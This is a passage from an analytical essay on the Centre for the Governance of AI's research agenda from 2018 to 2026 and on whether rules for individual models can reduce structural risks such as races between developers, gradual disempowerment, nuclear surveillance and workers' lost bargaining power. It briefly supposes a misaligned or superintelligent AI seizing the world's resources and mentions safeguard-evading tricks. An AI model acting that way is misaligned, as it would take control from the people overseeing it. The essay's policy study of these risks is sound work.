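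Dafoe contrasted this with the *product model*, in which the value of research lies in the written answers it produces. The product model suits work on a vaccine, where everyone knows what the finished product should do. He thought it was badly wrong about AI governance research because it left out too much of the value, and guessed that about 80% of that value came from assets other than the written product. He thought the written product mattered more in technical AI safety work, but still accounted for less than half the value.

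Suppose a researcher spends a year writing a paper on how inspectors could check an AI treaty. On the product model, the year was wasted if nobody uses the paper. Dafoe's model also counts the expertise she gained in inspection, the contacts she made among the few officials who care about it and the assistant she trained. Five years later, a government opens talks on a quite different treaty and needs someone who can learn the details in a week. By Dafoe's estimate, four-fifths of the value of her year comes from being prepared to do this. The figure was a personal judgement, and he did not show how he reached it.

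Dafoe applied this to international control of AI, which he considered one of the most important problems in the field. He predicted that any plan written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", though trying to write one could still teach people a lot. His evidence came from the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, including espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe, the technical details of making a bomb, and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and Baruch. To be useful, an expert would have needed to understand all this as it happened and to have the trust of the decision-makers.

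Dafoe found it ironic that the best way to train good advisers may still be to have them write good papers. Similarly, governments award research grants for scientific quality but justify the spending partly by the research's by-products.

He also said that the balance should shift toward the written product as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution. His extreme example was drafting the constitution of an important new institution. GovAI's later course fits this description fairly well. It moved from general research to detailed proposals, and Anderljung helped draft the European code of practice.

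Garfinkel wrote in 2024 that the present moment was in many ways "one for which we have been preparing for years". On its own, this is weak evidence that GovAI had prepared, because he was writing an annual report that asked for donations, and almost any organisation can claim in hindsight to have prepared for its success. Dafoe's essay is better evidence because he wrote it before the event. The frontier paper's author list also supports the claim, since many people who had passed through GovAI were by then in useful positions at companies and elsewhere.

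Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that he had gone to DeepMind for much the same reason. He was already informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and he thought he could advise them better from inside, where he could see which decisions they faced. He believed that at critical moments in history, much depends on who is present and what ideas they bring.

Garfinkel also complained in 2024 that concrete policy proposals were "in short supply". On Dafoe's view, this shortage was to be expected even after seven or eight years of preparation, because the field had been training people rather than accumulating plans. That makes his model hard to disprove, because a lack of finished proposals in 2023 would fit either a successful plan or a group that had spent too long on theory.

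The plan also does not explain why GovAI chose to work on frontier models. Someone who had read only Dafoe's essay in 2020 might have expected GovAI to use its main opportunity for influence to draft an agreement between the United States and China instead.

### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

Demand from governments is the best-supported explanation. Anderljung named it as a cause in 2021, and he and his colleagues then spent much of the next three years answering officials' questions. Progress in language models has nearly as much support. It best explains the choice of subject, but the clearest testimony for it dates from July 2023, when the frontier paper was already out.

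Dafoe's plan ranks third among the causes. It set out in advance the conditions for turning to written proposals, and it explains why GovAI's people were so well placed, but it was too general to predict what they would propose. The exit from Oxford, which Garfinkel credited with making more policy work possible, ranks fourth. It probably had a large effect on how many people GovAI could hire.

The evidence that AI companies redirected GovAI's research is weak, though their staff probably limited how far the joint proposals went. The evidence that funders redirected it is weaker, because the timing doesn't fit and GovAI departed from Muehlhauser's list on several points. Staff turnover is the least supported explanation, since most of the core researchers stayed.

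Some of these causes cannot be separated. From 2020 to 2022, governments were drafting AI policy while few members of the public had heard of large language models, so demand from officials could have influenced GovAI's work on its own. After ChatGPT, officials wanted advice largely because of what the models could do, and nobody can say how much of GovAI's work in 2023 responded to the officials and how much to the models. GovAI's exit from Oxford and its closest tie to an AI company both came from Dafoe's move to DeepMind, which he made partly to carry out his own plan.

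Even the funder's views and GovAI's strategy had partly developed together. The people Dafoe thanked for comments on his 2020 essay included Garfinkel, who would soon run GovAI; Anderljung, who would lead its policy team; and Muehlhauser.

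## Which structural questions were dropped, kept or taken up again?

GovAI published far less about war and great-power politics after 2021. Its economic research continued, largely because one economist kept writing it. By 2025 it had taken up several older questions again, usually as practical work on labour markets, AI agents or company policies.

### Three publication lists compared

GovAI listed 24 main publications for 2021, 37 for January 2023 to March 2024, and 28 for 2025. The table below puts each publication in one group by main subject, judged from its title and any summary beside it. "Regulation and outside checks" covers what governments might require of AI and how outsiders test or audit it, while "company practice" covers what developers and researchers do themselves. "War and great-power politics" includes technological rivalry and international institutions. The table leaves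 out blog posts, opinion articles and submissions to governments.

| Main subject | 2021 | January 2023 to March 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and great-power politics | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Economics | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Domestic politics | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Regulation and outside checks | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Company practice | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Computing power | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| AI agents and cooperation between them | 2 | 1 | 7 |
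| Other | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 37 | 28 |

Titles on war and great-power politics fell from a third of the 2021 list to about a ninth of the next one. Their number also fell, even though the later list covers 15 months instead of 12. Titles on regulation, company practice and computing power together rose from a quarter of the list to about three-fifths.

Another reader would sort some of these titles differently. Two of the 2021 titles under war, on Chinese influence over technical standards and on which assets count as strategic, could go under economics. Two later titles, on industrial policy and on developers pausing together, are partly about races and could go under war. With all four changes, war's share of the titles would still fall from 25% to 16%. The count also gives a short working paper the same weight as a book-length report.

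All three lists include work by affiliates and other people GovAI did not employ. The 2021 list also has a separate section of seven works from GovAI's affiliate network, which the table omits because the later lists have no such section. Three of the seven are about security or international politics, so including them would make the later fall slightly steeper.

### War, history and the erosion of values

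All eight of the 2021 works on war and great-power politics had Dafoe or Jeffrey Ding as an author. In one joint paper, they argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military power broadly but slowly, through indirect gains in productivity. Dafoe also worked on more traditional questions in international relations, such as how states judge each other's resolve.

Dafoe then moved to DeepMind and Ding to George Washington University, where he teaches political science. Ding wrote a book on how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers, and later joined GovAI's board. Even in the list for 2023 and early 2024, two of the four titles in this group had one of them as an author. Their moves probably explain much of the decline of this subject.

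In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe raised the question of nuclear stability, listing the security of nuclear retaliation among the things AI might change, but no title in any of the three lists is mainly about it. The two men's departure cannot explain this neglect. GovAI seems hardly to have started on the question, at least in its main publications, so "dropped" is too strong a word.

GovAI's 2021 list included one paper on the balance between attack and defence, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, and one on historical cases of international control, Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan. The later lists included no papers on either topic. Dafoe had warned that lessons from such historical cases might not transfer well to AI, which involves different countries, private companies and broader interests. He still thought the failures worth studying, and he noted that clear successes in governing technology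 are rare. That shortage is a reason to expect modest results from history, but GovAI stopped after studying very few cases.

Value erosion, the fourth catastrophe in Dafoe's agenda, nearly disappeared too. The nearest title in the list for 2023 and early 2024 is Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. A similar idea, "gradual disempowerment", has since attracted attention elsewhere. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. They argue that all three serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to look after people, and voting and consumer choice may become weaker checks.

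### The questions that continued

Economics survived the change better than any other part of the early programme. Anton Korinek wrote or co-wrote all four economic works in the 2021 list and five of the six in the next list. In 2021 he and the Nobel laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz argued for steering technology towards uses that enhance the role of workers. In 2023 he and Jai Vipra wrote about whether foundation models would concentrate markets, and he also published scenarios for an economy with artificial general intelligence.

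Before it hired Sam Manning, GovAI had depended on academics for research on the effects of automating labour. It described Manning as its first staff researcher on the subject, which it expected to become more important. So the continuity in the lists reflects Korinek's interests more than GovAI's priorities before Manning joined.

Work on race dynamics continued mainly through Robert Trager. With Mckay Jensen and Nicholas Emery-Xu, he wrote about how the price of computing power affects the "safety tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe. His proposal to certify countries, described earlier, was also meant to limit competition between states. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers coordinate pauses based on tests of their models. The table lists it under company practice, but it also fits Dafoe's agenda, which had a section on how to avoid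 or end a race.

The agenda's questions about domestic power fared worse. Dafoe had asked whether surveillance, persuasion and robots would make totalitarian governments more durable. The closest work in 2023 was Eoghan Stafford's proposal to test advanced models for their usefulness to autocrats. This turned a question about a political system into one a company's testers could try to answer. Such a test might identify a model that is unusually good at finding dissidents, but it would be much less useful for judging whether a government could stay in power with thousands of cameras and ordinary software.

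Some of the apparently new work on computing power had roots in the 2018 agenda. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the inputs to AI and forecast its progress, partly because he thought many abilities might arrive at once. He illustrated this with a simple function in which progress equals the smallest of several inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose computing power and data are both at 1 but the quality of algorithms is at 0, and progress is therefore 0. If a breakthrough then raises the quality of algorithms to 1, progress jumps to 1, because the chips and data were already available. Dafoe called such a reserve an "overhang". On this view, anyone who wants to know how suddenly AI could improve has good reason to count chips. At least three of the seven publications on computing power from 2023 and early 2024 mainly measure trends in hardware, the data-centre industry, and how efficiency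 spreads capabilities. The new development in that period was the use of computing power as a tool of regulation.

The last part of Dafoe's agenda, ideal governance, covered values, institutions and positive visions of the future. Two papers on international governance continued the work on institutions. The lists have very little on values and nothing obviously devoted to positive visions, although a 2023 paper on what people mean by "democratising" AI touches on both.

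### Subjects that found other homes

Some of the early work led to new organisations. According to GovAI, a 2020 paper by Dafoe and others on open problems in cooperative AI resulted in the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. GovAI's team page listed Lewis Hammond, a GovAI affiliate, as the foundation's acting executive director. One of GovAI's first research scholars founded an organisation that arranges discussions about governing AI between American and Chinese researchers.

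Other people took their subjects to existing institutions. By 2021 Remco Zwetsloot, who had developed the idea of structural risk with Dafoe, was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, publishing on American visa restrictions for Chinese students. Waqar Zaidi, the historian who studied the Baruch Plan, teaches in Lahore, and Baobao Zhang, who studied public opinion on AI, teaches at Syracuse University. Oxford University still has a group working on the subject after GovAI's departure, the AI Governance Initiative, where GovAI board member Toby Ord works.

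Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the Windfall Clause, became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. The institute has published *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review that begins with the questions of what forms advanced AI might take, how it might develop and how soon. Dafoe's 2018 agenda opened with much the same questions.

When researchers change jobs, they do not necessarily take their whole subject with them. Zwetsloot's work on visas is about competition between states for talent, which is only one strand of his earlier thinking. But GovAI was no longer one of very few places to study the politics of AI, so its shorter list of subjects does not mean the whole field had narrowed as much.

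### *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*

In May 2024, less than a year after the frontier paper, Anderljung was the senior author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which discussed the limits of controlling models. The paper argued that governments and companies were concentrating too much on controlling which dangerous abilities AI systems have and who can get them. It called such measures "capability-modifying". Examples are safety training, restricted release and the rules in the frontier paper.

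They gave three reasons why these measures would not be enough. The first was the falling cost of training. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps individuals, which they thought both impractical and undesirable. A rule for only the most advanced models of the day would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover older abilities, which would keep spreading.

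Safeguards also fail, and some developers release models without any. Finally, restrictions can block good uses. A model with no information about viruses cannot help students or vaccine researchers any more than it can help a terrorist make a virus.

The argument about cost resembles the one Kapoor and Narayanan had made a year earlier, that licensing could gain only a few years. Bernardi and colleagues largely accepted that the time was limited and focused on how people should use it. They recommended releasing models in stages, partly because this gives society longer to prepare.

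They used "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or how far it has spread. They took the distinction from climate policy, where governments can either cut emissions or build defences against the warming that happens anyway.

The paper follows a harm through five stages: someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Capability limits act before the first two stages, and adaptation acts before the other three. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret files, then sells the files to a foreign state. Society could respond in three ways:

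- **Avoid** the dangerous use. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, and a credible threat of punishment may deter the criminal.
- **Defend** against the first harm. Staff can learn to recognise fake emails, and the company can let only a few people open its most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** the damage. The company can keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the foreign state cannot rely on what it bought.

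That example is ordinary misuse. Another, much closer to the early agenda, doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Institutions come to rely on AI for important decisions because it seems cheaper or better than people. As the AI's work becomes harder for people to check, they use other AI systems to check it. In time AI might replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders. Bernardi and colleagues cited Dafoe's 2018 agenda here and used his term "value erosion".

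Governments could avoid this by limiting automation in the most important roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, as they require trials of new medicines. They could defend against it by requiring human approval for some decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. If an AI decision-maker proved harmful, a public agency could remove it. This is the weakest of the three measures, since it works only if the agency has not handed its own decisions to AI.

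Bernardi and colleagues revived only one part of the 2019 argument about structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had wanted people to look further back than the last step before a disaster. Bernardi and colleagues also looked beyond that step, but mostly at what happens after a model exists. Their causal chain begins when somebody develops a capability, so it leaves out why competition led them to develop it so quickly.

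Their case against relying only on capability limits is strong, but the evidence that society can adapt fast enough is much weaker. They offered their examples as a way to think of possible measures, without claiming that any particular one would work. They also pointed out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. An AI ability may spread in a year or two.

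The paper cautioned readers not to take it as an argument against controlling models, and called such controls "a crucially important component of risk management". GovAI's report on 2024 similarly placed the paper under frontier regulation, as part of GovAI's work on the limits of that approach. The paper therefore corrected the 2023 programme without abandoning it.

### The research mix in 2025

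AI agents were GovAI's biggest new subject in 2025. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a task, such as phoning a shop to place an order, with little supervision. GovAI published seven papers on agents that year, compared with one in the 15 months to March 2024.

The best known of them, by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that influence how they interact with people, institutions and one another. If a customer tells an agent to place an illegal order, for example, training the agent to follow instructions does not assure the shop that anyone will be held responsible. A protocol that links each agent to a verified user could provide that assurance, much as websites already check who is logging in. Other infrastructure could limit how agents interact, or detect harmful actions and help undo them.

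This is a practical kind of structural thinking, because it is meant to improve the setting in which agents act as well as the agents themselves. Cooperative AI also returned, in a report by Hammond, Chan and 42 others on the risks that arise when many advanced AI systems interact. Dafoe had warned in his 2018 agenda of dangers that no single system causes, and by 2025 developers were selling the kind of systems that could produce them.

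Competition between developers also reappeared, in a study of policies that AI companies had published. Some of these policies let a company relax a safeguard if a competitor has released a similar model without it. GovAI reported that its researchers had identified concerns with this practice. A company may reason that its own model adds little danger once a comparable one is available, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful can lower the standard for all. The race models of 2022 described much the same problem using two imaginary states.

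GovAI's work on economics grew more than the table shows, because much of it appeared in shorter pieces. Manning wrote or co-wrote five of the eight items that GovAI listed separately as other outputs, on subjects including job losses and export policy. He also helped estimate American companies' exposure to language models, meaning the share of their workers' tasks that the models could speed up. On average, the models could directly speed up 17% of a company's tasks, and 47% if the company built them partly into its software. These figures are not forecasts of job losses.

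Later work also followed up on the Windfall Clause. In 2024 Manning and Saffron Huang published "Predistribution over Redistribution: Beyond the Windfall Clause". In 2025 they wrote again about sharing AI's future wealth, and Manning, Claire Dennis and others examined how countries could share AI's benefits.

Most of the remaining work in 2025 continued the programme of 2023. GovAI set up a team on company risk management and another on threat modelling. Luca Righetti's model of bioterrorism is a good example of the second team's approach. It assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or a related subject to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six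 subject experts and five skilled forecasters reached similar middle estimates, but with great uncertainty. This is careful work on misuse and more useful to a regulator than a general warning, but it does not address why a company might release such a system.

None of GovAI's 28 main publications in 2025 was mainly about war or great-power politics, but in September it held a private discussion with the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, on Britain's place in international AI policy and whether the country could mediate between the United States and China.

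### Plans for 2026

Besides military AI and the automation of AI research, GovAI's plans for 2026 included studying society's resilience to harm from AI and how AI could increase innovation and economic growth. The work on resilience would continue the argument of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. The risk-management team also planned to study how a company should take into account the danger from its competitors' models.

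Work on military AI could bring GovAI back to the questions about war that it had mostly dropped after 2021. That would depend largely on whether researchers asked how one state's weapons change its rivals' choices, or only what those weapons can do. GovAI warned that its priorities might change substantially during the year. Its plans did not mention historical cases of international control, and they covered value erosion only to the extent that resilience might include it.

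## Can rules for individual models reduce structural risk?

Rules for individual models can reduce structural risk that comes from competition between developers, because when a rule binds every company, each can be cautious with less risk of falling behind the others. They do much less to prevent harms caused by AI working well, such as a war that starts after one state uses AI to find another's hidden missiles.

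### The objection

Structural harm can occur without a faulty model or a malicious user. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its users specified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe co-wrote at Google DeepMind, defines structural harms partly as those that fixing any single AI system would not have prevented.

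Model rules, by contrast, mostly target dangerous abilities in one model at a time. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, criticises both the frontier paper and the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on model evaluation for this. Mehta compares them to the part of banking regulation that strengthens each bank separately, which did not stop risks from building up across banks before the 2008 crisis. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act on similar grounds. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" but at times traces the risk to particular abilities of frontier models, and so overlooks what may happen when many AI agents interact.

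Both premises are largely right, although rules for models also cover some company conduct, such as security and the treatment of whistleblowers. A world in which every model complies could therefore still be dangerous, though not necessarily as dangerous as one without the rules.

### The reply

Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves named regulation and legal liability as ways to relieve structural pressure within a country. Such rules work even if companies accept them "begrudgingly", as long as every company knows the others must obey them too.

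Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend a month testing a new model. The table gives one company's profit, in invented units.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 9 | 5 |
| Company skips the tests | 12 | 8 |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns 3 more by skipping the test. Both companies therefore skip it and earn 8 each, although each would earn 9 if both tested. If the regulator catches every company that skips, any fine above 3 makes testing more profitable. If the regulator catches only half, the fine must exceed 6. Such a rule counts as a structural remedy because it works without making either company more conscientious.

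Liability can have the same effect, but only where a court can trace the harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had called licensing infeasible in 2023, compared the vehicle and social media industries in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a vehicle fails, people can usually identify the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what social media has done to society, so its owners have had less reason to make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble vehicles and others to resemble social media. Many structural harms would be like those of social media, too widespread to attribute to one company.

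The reply also covers only half of the 2019 argument. A fine for skipping tests changes how competition affects the way companies build AI, but not how AI affects everyone else's situation. For example, two companies could test their models thoroughly and then sell them to rival navies.

### Companies that cut safety work

If companies are cutting safety work to stay ahead, requiring tests alone may not help, because a company may ignore the results. Requiring reports lets officials see when a company has skipped the work, though a report can also alarm a rival that learns it is behind. Requiring a licence before release would help most, because no company could gain time by releasing its model before the tests were finished. Companies would still race to train the next model, and they would press the regulator to hurry.

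The penalties now in force may be too small to change a developer's choice. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue for a large company. A month's lead over a rival could be worth more than either fine. This comparison is rough because a company that breaks the rules also risks bad publicity, lawsuits and, in Europe, an order to withdraw its model.

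Besides competition, organisational drift can weaken safety inside a company. Staff get used to small departures from safe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers, however capable their models are, are prone to the kind of drift that preceded the *Challenger* explosion, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An outside regulator can hold a company to a standard that its staff have stopped noticing. But American officials had certified the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, so a licence helps only if the regulator does not drift too.

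Mehta would add rules that respond to the whole industry. A trick that gets round one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single company has finished its review. Mehta therefore wants developers to report such findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to teams with prepared responses. Each model would also get a score for how much damage it could do if it were misaligned:

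score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant with 10²⁶ operations and rates its autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.1. The score is 5 × 10²⁴. If the company then connects the assistant to most of its internal systems and the reach rises to 0.8, the score rises eightfold to 4 × 10²⁵, but the assistant's status under a compute threshold stays the same because its training compute has not changed.

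A higher score would bring more audits, tighter security or slower deployment. The requirements would also tighten for all the leading developers when the industry's scores rose quickly, much as regulators can make banks hold more capital during a credit boom. This is a clever way to deal with a race, because the rules would become stricter just when companies most wanted to relax them. But the scheme is untested and covers only systems that developers use internally. It would also begin as a voluntary pilot, so the most reckless company could decline to join.

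### Better surveillance and nuclear war

A state that can track its rival's missiles and submarines may frighten the rival into striking first. Testing the AI systems used for tracking could reduce one part of this danger, since a system that raises fewer false alarms is less likely to start a war by mistake. But a system that passes its tests is also better at finding submarines, which gives the rival more to fear.

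A licence would do little, because the developer's main customer would be the government that issues the licences. At most, it could stop the developer from selling the system abroad. The system might also be a narrow one, built only to analyse sonar or satellite images, which the frontier paper left to other laws. If the developer reported confidentially to its home government, that government would learn what it could now do, but its rival would still have to guess.

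A treaty suits the problem better than rules for individual models. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, one of the successes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences because a state whose defences worked well enough to block retaliation might be tempted to attack. The United States withdrew in 2002. A modern equivalent might keep tracking systems out of the waters where submarines patrol, but inspectors would find software much harder to check than a missile site.

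Even if such a war is unlikely, it is the clearest example of a danger that grows as the technology becomes more reliable.

### Workers' bargaining power

Workers can bargain partly because employers need them. If an AI system can quickly take over the work of striking clerks, the strike costs the employer little. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in this way. They also expect people to lose influence as consumers, since most households pay for what they buy out of wages. In the United States, pay for labour has long made up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly make what working people want. That could change if most income came from owning AI.

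A test for dangerous abilities would not flag a model that replaces clerks. Regulators could measure how many office tasks a model can do, but they would have no obvious threshold for banning its sale, because the same ability makes it useful. Safety tests might even speed up the replacement of clerks, since employers will more readily give work to a system that has passed them. A government could attach a levy to a model's licence, but an ordinary tax would be simpler and would also apply to companies whose models are too small to need a licence.

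Reporting requirements would be more useful. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Developers hold some of the necessary data. A government could use these figures to detect that workers' economic position was weakening, but collecting them would not give workers bargaining power.

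Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing income from AI and using some of the money to subsidise human work. They admit that this has a drawback, because people who live on public payments depend on the state's goodwill. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical forum post, replies that people would still own the capital, so they would receive the income from AI and could use AI to invest it. But the post accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much of this capital. Its argument therefore offers little reassurance to workers who own no shares, whatever it implies for humanity as a whole.

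### Concentration of political power

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to the oil-rich states that political scientists call rentier states. A ruler with oil money depends less on taxpayers and has less reason to give them a say. Automated police would also make a ruler less dependent on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

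A test could show whether a model will help someone plan a coup or identify dissidents, but not whether a tax office, a court and a police force, each using AI lawfully, had together left citizens with less influence. Governments would have to report on themselves to reveal that. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, as well as the complexity of legislation, since voters can't easily challenge laws that only machines can follow.

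Licensing could make this danger worse. It would let an elected government restrain a company that had become too powerful, but it would also let officials decide which companies may operate and who gets early access to their models. The American interventions of 2026 have made that worry less hypothetical. Protection would require limits on the licensing body, such as published criteria and independent courts.

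### States that do not share the rules

Even if a law binds every company in one country, other countries can choose not to adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some states give up economic gains to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may end up in the states where people have the least power.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gave the example of Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. The policy lasted about 200 years, helped by the sea around Japan. In 1853, Americans arrived in steamships armed with cannon and demanded trade, and within about 15 years a revolution had begun a period of rapid modernisation. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that historians of technology like to say a new technology merely opens.

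If rules for individual models cover any model offered to a country's residents, as "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested, a foreign company that wants those customers has to obey them. This helps with companies that cut safety work, but not with a foreign army that builds a system for its own use.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that states will compete by neglecting safety. A country that lets its hospitals use unreliable AI mostly harms its own patients, so it gains little. They point out that the nuclear arms race led to no similar race in nuclear power, where people near the plants faced the danger and often turned against the industry. American state legislatures introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, despite talk of a race with China. The argument is persuasive about accidents, which were its subject. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly set military AI aside, and a state that replaced its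 workers with AI first might well win customers from states that had protected theirs.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The labour and political cases would probably develop over years, whereas writers on existential risk have usually imagined a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden kind "decisive" and the gradual kind "accumulative". A decisive catastrophe could occur if a superintelligent system seized the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

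Her main scenario is set around 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of advanced AI to prevent decisive catastrophes, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. She proposes a network of bodies to deal with accumulative catastrophes, each monitoring one part of society and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do. She answers the objection that nobody could predict such complicated effects by arguing that the complexity is a reason to monitor them. But she acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which warning signs to look for. Her reply is a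 good argument for research, but officials cannot enforce a threshold if nobody knows where it is.

Rules for individual models could also help more in this scenario than the contrast suggests. The cyberattack that sets off the collapse is ordinary misuse, and a test for dangerous abilities might have led a company to withhold the model used in it. But society would still be fragile, and another shock could have the same effect.

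Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern with gradual harms, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, but think these harms are unlikely to end civilisation. They worry less about attackers and more about companies and governments that use AI to pursue their own interests. They propose building resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. This is close to the "adaptation" that GovAI researchers had recommended a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor class licences, export controls and bans on open weights as "nonproliferation". They think nonproliferation makes society more brittle because too much would depend on a few models and companies, a concern they had raised in 2023.

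They still support parts of the frontier programme. Their list of policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be includes transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also concede that some of their other measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Reporting is much easier to defend than licensing because people can support it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.

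Kulveit and colleagues take the gradual scenario further than Kasirzadeh. Theirs needs no final shock, because each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. It expects that a few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and they would deal with each other often enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The post estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

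If that is right, tests for misalignment become more valuable, because they address one of the two likely routes to disaster. They do little to address the other, which is the concentration of power.

Kulveit answered objections like this in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People say that the state can regulate the economy, culture can restrain the state, or people with money can shape culture. Each reply is reasonable alone, he argues, but each relies on an institution that is also coming to need people less. This is a good response to anyone who considers only one institution at a time, but it is less effective at explaining why a few well-informed leaders would fail to cooperate.

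Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their scenarios only make things worse, whereas people in earlier periods organised against technologies that threatened them. Jedlička also uses the image of the open door, but argues that people choose whether to go through it. He expects conflict over AI to change its course, and thinks fear of what is coming could cause upheaval before the technology does. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but it is weaker as reassurance, because strikes and votes work best while employers and governments still depend on the people who take part in them.

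### Should the most urgent dangers come first?

A supporter of model rules could accept much of this and still want to regulate dangerous models first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists misuse and crime, unreliable information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, while structural effects are building up gradually in employment and education. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand a slow danger better once it has begun, and will have more capable AI to help them respond. A sudden takeover might give them no chance to learn or respond.

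Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their approach to AGI safety because each risk often needs its own solution, which may require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create. They still expected their technical work to help indirectly. If engineers learn to train models to follow loosely worded aims, legislators could require models to pursue aims that are hard to express as precise tests.

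Justin, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view of timing, arguing that people can reduce structural risks only by understanding them well in advance. His example is the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried that Britain would run out of coal. Because Jevons didn't expect the country to overcome that problem, he did not explore what would happen if people kept burning fossil fuels for another century. Misuse and misalignment might similarly be real problems today, but not the main one. One example chosen with hindsight proves little, but it shows how an obvious danger can distract people from a larger one.

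Waiting to address a harm makes less sense if the harm would take away people's means of responding, as the loss of bargaining power would. Some structural risks can also become urgent suddenly. Fear over hidden missiles could build for years, but in a crisis leaders might have only hours to decide. The urgent need to test models now is therefore a poor reason to put off a treaty on nuclear surveillance.

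Laws about models are easier to write. A legislature can order a company to run a test or report an incident within 15 days, but it cannot simply order that workers keep their bargaining power. Yet legislatures have long dealt with concentrated power through competition law, the right to strike and limits on governments' emergency powers. They could strengthen those laws without first deciding which AI models are dangerous.
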